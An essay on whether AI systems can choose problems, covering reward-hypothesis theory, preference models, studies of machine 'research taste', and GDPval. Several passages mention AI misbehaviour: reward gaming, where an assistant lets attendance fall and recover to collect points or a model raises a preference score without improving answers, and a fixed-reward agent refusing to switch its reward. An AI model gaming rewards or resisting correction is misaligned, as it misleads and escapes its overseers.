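Bowling and colleagues identify what a goal must satisfy for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among lotteries that produce histories with given probabilities. They show that a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the latest step, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

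*Completeness* requires that, of any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a donor offers to pay for either home visits to dying patients or vaccinations for children, and the manager can't rank them. She isn't indifferent, because then an extra £10 for vaccinations would settle the matter, and it doesn't. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) mentions happiness and justice as values that may be incomparable, and also a walk on the beach and breakfast. The manager will have to accept one of the offers, but that doesn't mean she prefers it. A reward function would assign a number to each and so impose an exchange rate that she doesn't have.

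*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A patient may not care whether he waits 10 minutes or 11, 11 or 12, and so on up to two hours, yet he certainly prefers 10 minutes to two hours. This is the least worrying of the failures, because a designer can subtract a tiny amount from the reward for every minute of waiting, and the patient would probably agree that this is what he meant.

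*Independence* requires that a preference between A and B stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option C. An ordinary safety limit can violate this requirement. Suppose the manager wants to see as many patients as possible while keeping the expected number of serious errors to at most one a year.

| Plan | Patients a day | Expected errors a year | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
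| A | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 120 | 2 | No |
| C | 50 | 0 | Yes |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 75 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Toss a coin between B and C | 85 | 1 | Yes |

She prefers A to B, but she prefers a coin flip between B and C to one between A and C. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that maximising one quantity under a limit on another doesn't always fit the reward hypothesis. A defender of independence can reply that her limit is badly designed, since half the time she would end up running a plan she had forbidden. That is a good criticism of limits on averages, though people do set them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out that independence also excludes some ways of being cautious about risk.

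*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A manager who regards patients' privacy as absolute would reject this. Let A be a shorter queue, B the present queue, and C a leak of everyone's records. She would say that a shorter queue isn't worth any chance of a leak, however small. But she keeps the records on a computer for convenience, which carries some risk of a leak, so her behaviour suggests that some gamble between A and C would be exactly as good to her as B.

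Bowling and colleagues call their own addition *temporal γ-indifference*. If the same step $t$ comes before two possible futures A and B, it may shrink the difference in value between them but may not reverse it:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big],\qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le 1$$

Here $u$ is utility, $t\cdot A$ means the step $t$ followed by $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a fixed number for each kind of step. Reminders break this condition. Sending a reminder is better than not sending one if the patient has heard nothing, but worse if the patient received one an hour ago. The earlier reminder reverses the preference, which no positive $\gamma$ can do, and a $\gamma$ of zero would make the manager indifferent. A second lunch or a joke told twice breaks the condition in the same way, so it excludes many ordinary goals.

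Goals that do satisfy all five conditions can be written very compactly. With four kinds of step, there are over a million possible ten-step histories, but four rewards and four values of $\gamma$ are enough to rank them all, so a limited amount of judgement covers a huge number of cases.

But the proof derives the numbers from the person's preferences. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the form of a sentence and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until somebody connects it with a preference. If the manager hasn't decided how much a shorter queue is worth, she can't use the theorem to work it out.

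Small changes in how a reward is written can also change what it encourages. Abel and Ho describe a runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time and would do best by repeatedly getting slower and faster again. If the manager gives a point for every percentage point by which attendance rises, the assistant can let it fall from 90% to 80%, raise it back to 90% and collect the same ten points again. If she also subtracts a point for every percentage point lost, the total depends only on where attendance started and ended, so letting it fall and recover earns nothing.

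### One reminder a day

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already asked what a reward can express, starting from behaviour. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who learns only from the reward she gives him. What the task is and how Alice conveys it are separate questions, much as a frame is separate from its specification. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state Bob might be in, and a task can then take three forms:

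- a set of acceptable policies, with all the others unacceptable
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some of them unranked
- a ranking of trajectories, meaning particular sequences of states and actions, which may also be partial

Rankings can express more than a goal can. An agent that stands still and one that walks into a fire both fail the goal "reach the exit", but a ranking can place standing still above walking into the fire. A ranking of trajectories can also express a task with a fallback, such as reaching the exit safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty steps.

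For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works. Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. In the clinic's version, a program decides every morning and evening whether to send a patient a reminder. Its only input is the time of day. The manager wants one reminder a day and doesn't mind when, so "morning only" and "evening only" are acceptable, while "both" and "neither" are not.

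Let $m_1$ be the reward for sending in the morning and $m_0$ the reward for not sending, with $e_1$ and $e_0$ for the evening. The acceptable policies earn $m_1+e_0$ and $m_0+e_1$ a day, and the unacceptable ones earn $m_1+e_1$ and $m_0+e_0$. Whatever the four rewards are,

$$(m_1+e_0)+(m_0+e_1)=(m_1+e_1)+(m_0+e_0)$$

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. Giving later rewards less weight does not change this, because it multiplies all the morning rewards by one number and all the evening rewards by another.

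In this case the manager can simply reward "morning only". The program will then send one reminder a day, and the only loss is the freedom she was willing to give it. A designer who already knows one good policy can always reward the agent for following it, but the reward is then just a set of rules in another form, and the agent has nothing left to discover.

Abel and colleagues also found failures outside contrived cases. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. More sets lacked one as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both, so Alice has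 to know which environment Bob will work in.

Another of their counterexamples involves policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, since the policies produce identical histories. That is reasonable for a program that sends reminders, but a manager choosing a receptionist may care what the receptionist would do in a fire, even if there never is one.

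### Longer memory or more numbers

The reminder task becomes easy if the reward can depend on history. The manager gives the program one point each evening if it has sent exactly one reminder since the morning. She can get the same result with a Markov reward by adding "already sent one today" to the program's state. More generally, Bowling and colleagues show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is then the change it makes to the utility of the history so far.

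Such a reward can be impractical, because thirty days of morning and evening decisions produce more than a billion billion possible records of what the program did, and nobody can score each one separately. The manager avoids this because she knows only today's reminders matter. Choosing what to remember is a framing decision, as is adding a column for whether anyone uses the feature the software team wants to rewrite.

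A designer can also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the two-state problem with two rewards and a minimum for each. In the clinic example, one reward adds a point for each reminder and must total at least 2, while the other subtracts a point for each one and must total at least −8. Each point counts for 90% of what it would have counted half a day earlier. Together, the minimums keep the discounted number of reminders between 2 and 8.

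| Policy | Discounted number of reminders | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | No |
| Evening only | 4.7 | Yes |
| Morning only | 5.3 | Yes |
| Both | 10 | No |
| Toss a coin each time | 5 | Yes |

Miura proves that this approach can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies in any finite environment, as long as the policies involve no chance and any two that visit the same states and take the same actions equally often receive the same verdict. The last row of the table shows why the restriction on chance matters. A program that tosses a coin each time sends two reminders on a quarter of days and none on another quarter, yet it meets both minimums. On average, it makes the same choices as an even mixture of the two good policies, so no other choice of rewards and minimums could exclude it while allowing both. Adding a memory of one fact therefore works better for this task than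 adding any number of scores.

Even so, several numbers may represent a conflict between values more accurately than one. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal reply to Silver and colleagues, argues against relying on a single number, or scalar. But a system with separate scores for home visits and vaccinations still needs some way to decide between them.

### Who chooses the higher score

Suppose engineers build a system that chooses frames. It uses the clinic's records to compare reminders with a minibus, and picks whichever promises the greater improvement in health per pound. It might well find the minibus option that the manager overlooked, but somebody still chose health per pound as the measure. Reminders might do more good in total, while the minibus might do more for the district with the poorest health. The system's choice would then depend on whether it was built to maximise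 the total or to put the worst-off first. Another system could choose between those two measures, but only by using a higher-level measure, which somebody would also have to choose.

Engineers already face a small version of this. They often build a robot's reward from several components, such as progress on the task, smoothness and a penalty for movement. According to *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on a single task typically optimises one fixed way of combining these, whereas multi-task learning considers a set of combinations. A robot trained on the set is more flexible, but something still has to choose the combination for each job.

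This regress can end, because a system can begin to choose among frames by using a standard it was given. AlphaZero, for example, never chose to value winning, yet it played well. The regress would be vicious only if a system had to choose every standard before using it, since it could then never choose anything. A system does not have to do this, for the same reason that Ryle's opponents were wrong about instructions.

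Anyone can still ask why any standard is the right one, and then ask the same about the standard used to answer. This regress doesn't prevent a choice, because nobody has to answer every such question before acting. But it shows that at any given moment a system is relying on some standard that it didn't use a higher one to select.

The same is true of people. The manager wants fewer missed appointments because she wants patients to get treatment, and she wants that because she thinks illness is bad. That last view came from her upbringing, her profession and, further back, evolution, not from scoring the alternatives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) distinguishes a terminal goal that operates across generations from the instrumental goals, such as regulating temperature, that operate within an organism's lifetime. No organism chose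 the terminal goal. If having an unchosen final standard prevents a machine from being a framer, it also prevents the manager from being one.

Shipper could answer that the manager's standards are her own, whereas the machine's belong to its makers. That difference may be important, but it is part of the claim about ends and needs its own defence. The regress can't be that defence, because it applies to any chooser, regardless of whose standards they use.

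The way standards change is a better ground for a difference. The manager may set a target, watch her staff drop unreliable patients to meet it, and find that she cares about those patients more than she had realised. She then revises what she would have called her highest aim because of a result several levels below it. Savage instead kept his postulates and changed his answers to Allais's puzzle to fit them. Somebody else might have kept the answers and given up a postulate. People's standards have no fixed highest level, because a judgement about a particular case can overturn a principle or be overturned by one.

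An agent that maximises a fixed reward can't judge whether that reward is the right one. If it is rewarded for patient attendance and considers switching to a reward for health, it will judge the switch by its effect on attendance, and refuse if attendance would fall, however much healthier the patients would be. This limitation comes from fixing the reward. Designers can instead make an agent uncertain about what its reward should be, so that it has a reason to look for evidence and accept correction.

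Incomplete preferences are useful here, though they looked like a defect when the goal was to write everything down as a reward. A manager who can't yet rank home visits against vaccinations still has something to find out, perhaps by spending a day with each. A complete ranking would already contain an answer, and nothing in the ranking would prompt her to reconsider it if it was wrong.

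## Whether judgement can be learned from examples

Kant thought that people could practise judgement but not learn it from instruction. If practice is enough, a machine might also acquire judgement from many examples, without anybody stating what the good ones have in common. This possibility seriously challenges Shipper's argument. When people's choices of problem leave a record, a model can train on it to learn the framer's ability.

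Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called what people know but can't put into words *tacit knowledge*. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", citing our ability to pick out a familiar face from thousands without being able to say how. The cyclist in his *Personal Knowledge* (1958) is a better example. To stay upright, she steers into each fall along a curve whose radius must increase with the square of her speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and memorising it wouldn't keep a beginner on the bicycle.

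Polanyi described how tacit knowledge passes from one person to another. An apprentice watches a master at work and copies him, and so picks up rules that the master doesn't know he is following. People often cite Polanyi against AI, on the grounds that nobody can write a program for knowledge they can't state. That is a good argument against hand-written programs, but a model that learns from examples has more in common with the apprentice. Polanyi would probably have disliked this comparison, because he thought that all knowledge involves a person's commitment to it, but it depends only on his point that a skill can be learned from examples.

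### Fitting scores to choices

The experienced nurse can't explain how she spots an urgent case, but an engineer can show her the notes of two patients at a time and ask which one should see the doctor first. Most people find it easier to compare two things than to give each a mark out of 100.

A common way to learn from such answers uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each patient has a score $r$, and the chance that the nurse puts patient A ahead of patient B depends only on the difference between their scores:

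$$P(A\ \text{ahead of}\ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A's score is 2 and B's is 1, the nurse should choose A about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change that percentage.

In a *preference model*, a neural network computes the score from the patient's notes. Suppose that early in training it gives both patients a score of 1, so it predicts a 50% chance that the nurse will choose A, and she does. The network's penalty is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to her choice, so here the penalty is 0.69. The training algorithm then adjusts the network slightly to raise A's score and lower B's. Once the scores reach 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is 73% and the penalty is 0.31. The same adjustments change the scores of other patients with similar notes, so the network can rank patients whom the nurse never saw, even though nobody has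 written a rule about chest pain.

The formula does limit which preferences the scores can represent. Suppose a group of nurses choose patient A over patient B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time. Each gap in score must then be about 1.39, so the gap between A and C is about 2.77. The formula therefore predicts that the nurses will choose A over C 94% of the time. If they do so only 70% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results. Giving each patient a single number again forces a ranking on preferences that may not have one.

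Developers of language models use such scores as a reward. People compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns from their choices, and developers train the language model to write answers that score well, with the usual risk that it raises the score without improving the answers. The method is not restricted to answers. An engineer could show experienced clinic managers the records of many clinics, each with two possible projects, such as reminders and a minibus, and fit scores to the managers' choices. The resulting model would rank frames, although nobody had stated what makes a frame good.

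A model that imitates managers would also learn their mistakes. If most managers blame forgetful patients whatever the records show, a model that imitates them perfectly will do the same. The projects' results would be better training data than the managers' opinions, but results are much more expensive to collect because somebody has to run a project to get one.

### The argument from evolution

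Optimisation has produced framers before. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and nobody specified that it should produce creatures able to choose problems. Yet it produced people who can, including clinic managers and the toddlers whose self-chosen games Shipper contrasts with the obedience of AI agents. In his essay for Every, Shipper himself attributes people's head start over AI to "millions of years of evolutionary and cultural learning". If that learning produced the framer, it is hard to see why another optimiser could not.

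Evolution took aeons to produce judgement, but that doesn't set a minimum for other processes. Selection is slow partly because it can only keep or discard whole organisms, whereas training adjusts a model's numbers after every batch of examples, in a direction that reduces the error. A language model also learns from text by people whom evolution and culture had already shaped.

Reed (2026) makes a better argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*, which is that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that evolution had a diverse set to learn from. For most jobs, the text that models train on contains advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Many people have written about how to run a clinic, but few have recorded how they chose between reminders and a minibus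 and whether, months later, the choice proved right.

Reed warns that his essay contains "bombastic claims", and this one may be too strong, since commentary does teach a model something. The claim also concerns the source of the data, which he thinks companies will get by putting models to work throughout the economy. If he is right, the models will still learn, but slowly and expensively.

The other standard rejoinder is that evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who pursue other ends at the expense of that one, as when they use contraception. Similarly, a company that trained a system to improve patients' health might end up with a framer that cared about something else that had merely correlated with health during training. This is a good reason to worry about what a machine would choose, but no reason to think that it can't choose.

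### Picking the idea that will work

Scientific research is a convenient place to test learned judgement, because researchers have more ideas than they can pursue and they publish the results of many of them. They call the ability to choose well which ideas to pursue *taste*.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two ideas would work better before seeing any results. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, along with each method's scores on several benchmarks. The methods in a pair had the same goal, such as getting round a language model's safety training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 other pairs, in which at least one idea was too recent to be in its original training data.

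The trained system picked the winner 77% of the time. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect on the system's accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the harder pairs. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs, and the trained system was right on 29. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a researcher would spend before starting a project. Counting only the expert who turned out to be best on each topic raised the human score to 60%, still below the system's 64%.

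Two models picked winners more accurately when they did not have to explain their choices, a result that would have interested Polanyi. Training on only the winners raised GPT-4.1 from 51% to 77%, while training it to write out its reasoning before choosing left it at 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was poor because it came from a model that was close to guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports better explanations and a smaller gap in the same direction. A much smaller model, trained on 10,619 pairs from public leaderboards, picked the winner 77% of the time when it only had to choose and 71% when it also explained itself, compared with 61% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

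In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) describes a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts, comparing research ideas blind, rated those from language models as more novel than those from human researchers. When researchers carried out ideas from the study, the models' advantage disappeared. A preference model fitted to the experts' first ratings would have learned to favour ideas whose advantage did not last.

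Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 unpublished comparisons from that research. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system got 21 right, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each comparison was between a new idea and an existing method, so it would also help to know how a system that always chose the existing method would have scored.

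In all these comparisons, the research goal was supplied with each pair, so the models learned to choose between ways of reaching a given goal. This is similar to choosing between text and phone reminders after the manager has already concluded that patients forget.

### Learning taste from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model to judge the importance of research, using citations as the measure. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair were matched by field and date, and one had significantly more citations than the other. The model reads the titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning, and receives a reward of 1 if it picks the paper with more citations. It has to give the same answer when the order of the papers is swapped, so a model that always picks the first paper scores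 zero.

Training raised a mid-sized model's score on 1,000 test pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without such training, and the 1.1-point difference between the two models is too small to matter.

Shipper argues in his essay for Every that current models contain knowledge only of work that people have already done, while people know what needs doing now. If learned taste only reflected what used to be popular, it should get worse on later work. On papers published in 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs, the judge scored 83.1%. When Tong and colleagues trained a version only on computer science, it also improved in mathematics and physics. One year is a short time in most fields, but on this evidence a judge can apply what it learned from past work to new work.

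Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. The second model writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. After training, a panel of three large models preferred the second model's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Si and colleagues' results show why that matters, since a model can learn to write ideas that another model rates as important but that are not.

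Citations also measure what a research community already rewards, and the community can be wrong, sometimes for years in a fashionable field. *TIGER* (2026) instead fits a separate reward model to each researcher's own ratings of ideas. This respects differences in taste, but the model cannot show that a researcher's taste is bad.

### Designing experiments

A researcher deciding what experiment to run next has to think up the options as well as choose among them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people at this work on eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each task had a clear goal and a score. The model or person proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent carried out the experiments in every case. A run could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

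Jaffe and Sherburn define taste by the computing it saves. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. They recruited 24 experts and used the best expert attempt on each task as the human standard. Of 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

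Since December 2025, the best multiplier on this measure has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final results has doubled only about every fifteen months, with no sign of speeding up, so recent models have mainly become faster at reaching results that experts also reach.

The researchers then hid the score for four of the tasks, so the contestants knew that their work would be scored but not how. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Anthropic's Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, either fall could be due to chance. In almost every run, the models made their own test to replace the missing score. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data as a test, which often predicted the real score poorly, while Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. The models were guessing at a measure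 that someone else had already chosen, but a researcher who has no measure must start in much the same way.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the models' submissions against the literature, and it found no new component in any of them. The experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have needed one. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the tasks do not test whether anyone can pick a problem worth solving.

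Kanke gave models more freedom. Six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, received seven recent papers on language processing, with no suggestion of what to do next. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would reach a threshold the model had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of copies. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results.

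The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. Most of the proposals built on the paper in fairly predictable ways, and only 5% opened a new direction.

The models were less good at choosing among their own proposals. Their first choice was the experiment the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the first experiment the model wrote down worked about as well, because the models tended to start with an obvious follow-up and rank it first. Kanke had no human baseline, so the results don't show whether people would do better, and the experts' performance in Wen and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume they would.

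AI research agents can write far more experiments than there is computing time to run, because writing the code takes minutes while training a model can take days. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a system in which a learned model selects which of an agent's candidate experiments get computing time. People set up the project, but the model makes a choice within it that a research manager would otherwise make.

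### Six days with an open question

Every task in TasteVal had a score, though contestants couldn't always see it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent without any hint of the paper's approach. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

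Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, paid computing time for experiments and full internet access. The people who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the paper.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses also resembled the authors' own. But they were bad at deciding how much evidence would settle a question and when to start again. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

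Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later considered decisive. But the reviewers also raised minor objections, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have reconsidered their data or methods. They had the important facts, so the failure was in judging what mattered.

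Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all of the same faults, so the faults aren't specific to one model. But stronger models have appeared since, including the one that beat the experts in TasteVal.

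The results support a version of the empirical claim that present systems are worse at choosing problems than at solving them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents didn't choose the main question, but they had to choose many smaller ones, and they failed at this. The contrast with TasteVal suggests that one reason is that they had to decide for themselves whether an experiment had taught them anything. In TasteVal, each experiment returned a number, so a bad choice showed up within hours.

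### Discovering a goal and choosing a direction

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose goals a model has to discover. People can solve every game, but the best model score at the March 2026 release was 0.50%. By September, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models. It scored 99.9% with different software that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context.

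Even on the lower figure, models went in six months from almost never finding an unstated goal to finding it most of the time, so the March score was not proof of a lasting human advantage. But a player can tell when they have reached the designers' goal, because the level ends. The clinic manager gets no such signal when she identifies the right problem, and she may have to hire the minibus and wait several months before she knows.

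Two studies come closer to the choice of a goal by testing which research directions models prefer. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave eight models 80 choices between two ways to follow up a piece of research. One was a direction human researchers had proposed as future work, and the other was a plausible alternative. When models departed from the researchers' choice, different models often departed in the same way, which suggests that they share a taste of their own. It is harder to say whether that taste is worse than the researchers', because researchers may list the work they have money for, and some may not publish their best idea until they have finished working on it.

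*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' proposals with what research communities went on to publish. The agents mostly found the same literature and the same broad directions, but seldom arrived at the specific approaches researchers pursued. The paper concludes that they are limited "less by knowing what to work on than by deciding how to pursue it". This counts against the empirical claim in its simplest form, since the agents chose directions fairly well. The result also agrees with Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents began with sensible hypotheses and then investigated them badly.

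However, a broad direction is easier to get right than a specific plan. Any assistant would suggest "improve attendance" to the clinic, but that leaves open whether the clinic needs reminders or a bus. Comparing proposals with published work also can't identify a good direction that everyone missed. *IdeaTaste* reports that proposals that departed from human research tended to be weaker, so the agents probably weren't finding many good directions that researchers had overlooked.

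All these tests need some standard for a good choice, and the standards differ a good deal.

| Study | What the model chooses | What counts as a good choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | One of two methods for a given goal | Better results on benchmarks |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The next experiment on a given problem | A higher score for less computing |
| Tong and colleagues | The more important of two papers | More citations |
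| Kanke | The best of its own five experiments | The ratings of three models |
| *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* | One of two directions | The direction that researchers proposed |
| *IdeaTaste* | A direction and an approach | What researchers went on to publish |

The closer a test comes to assessing the choice of a problem, the more its standard depends on somebody's opinion. A researcher can run two methods to find out which works better, but to find out which of two problems was more worth solving, she would have to solve both, see what followed, and then decide how to compare a cure for one disease with a cure for another. The difficulty of making this comparison also limits training in how to choose problems.

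### Who sets the priorities

The AI laboratories are trying to automate their own research, so they have reason to find out how much of the choosing they can hand over. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise that work. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

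Both companies took these measurements themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. An AI company benefits if people think its models are capable, though it also knows more about its own research than any outsider. The word "leads" is also ambiguous, because a model can lead a project by planning the steps and assigning the work after a person has decided to pursue it.

Earlier outside evidence is consistent with this. Kanke cites METR's assessment of agents inside four leading laboratories in February and March 2026, in which METR found no sign that any laboratory left its research agenda or budget to agents. Anthropic's figure has risen a lot since then, so the assessment may be out of date. It also doesn't show whether agents choose badly or laboratories don't let them choose.

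The same question applies to OpenAI's results in mathematics. In August 2026 the company announced that an internal version of Astra had made progress on ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reports that OpenAI gave the model these problems and that each solution cost less than $2,000. He points out that OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If the model tried twelve problems and solved ten, it can solve nearly any problem people choose for it. If it tried a thousand, much of the skill may lie in knowing which ones to try, and nobody needed that skill because OpenAI could afford to try them all.

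People chose the problems in a public collection too. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians proposed its open problems and an editorial board reviewed them for mathematical interest. The collection includes only problems whose solutions a computer can check, so the choice also depended partly on the evaluator's convenience.

In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. We can't tell from the number of papers whether mathematicians gave the model a list of problems or the model drew up its own and discarded thousands of others as dull. A record of every problem the model attempted, and who suggested each one, would make it possible to test whether the problems it chose were as worth answering as those it was given. Mathematicians could judge them without knowing which were which.

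## What a score at human level shows about competence

A model's expert-level score on a test is evidence of expert-level competence only to the extent that the test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because nobody can observe an ability such as intelligence directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that testers must support their interpretation of a score with evidence, for example by showing that people with high scores also do well at other things the ability should help with.

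A test can mismeasure an ability by leaving out part of it or by rewarding something else. A driving test in an empty car park leaves out traffic, and a written driving test partly measures how well people read.

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, proposed treating validity as an argument and checking each step. The argument from "the model matched experts on these tasks" to "the model matches experts" goes roughly like this.

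1. The judges preferred the better work.
2. The model would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind.
3. Tasks of that kind are a fair sample of what the experts do at work.
4. Anyone who can do the tasks in a job can do the job.

Shipper objects to the last step, because a job often includes working out which tasks need doing. But the argument can also fail at an earlier step, for reasons unrelated to framing.

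### How GDPval compares models with experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to compare models with professionals on the professionals' own work. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, compliance officers and software developers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The selected occupations account for a large share of wages and involve mostly digital work.

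Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from 220, five for each occupation. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. At least three people reviewed every task, and one of them had to confirm that somebody else in the occupation could complete it with the information provided. This check makes the tasks fair, but it also removes the cases in which a professional has to notice that something is missing.

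Other experts in the same occupation graded the results by looking at the request and ranking unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first round. The graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the human expert's or better, so they preferred the expert's work slightly more than half the time. The paper's next sentence says that models matched or beat experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit that figure. Shipper's essay for Every gives 49% as the share of tasks on which the model beat the experts, but the paper's figure includes ties.

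By May 2026 the best models had reached about 85%, according to Every. More recently, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gave that model 1861 points on GDPval-AA v2, a later version of the benchmark that uses Elo ratings. An Elo rating compares a model with others on the list, so the 1861 can't be converted into a share of tasks on which the model would match an expert.

The judging is reasonably sound but noisy. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons removes much of this noise. A win rate also doesn't distinguish a narrow loss from a disastrous one. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker. They put about 3% of the failures in a category that included wrong diagnoses and recommendations of fraud.

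Somebody has to find those failures, and Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long that takes. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as an expert. But an expert who used it would spend 109 minutes checking its work, and with a win rate of 39% he would have to do the 404-minute task himself the other 61% of the time. He would need about 360 minutes per task on average, making him only 1.12 times as fast as before. At a win rate of 85% he would be 2.3 times as fast, and even with a model that never lost he would be only about 3.6 times as fast if he still checked everything. The calculation slightly understates the benefit of using the model, since colleagues and supervisors check people's work too.

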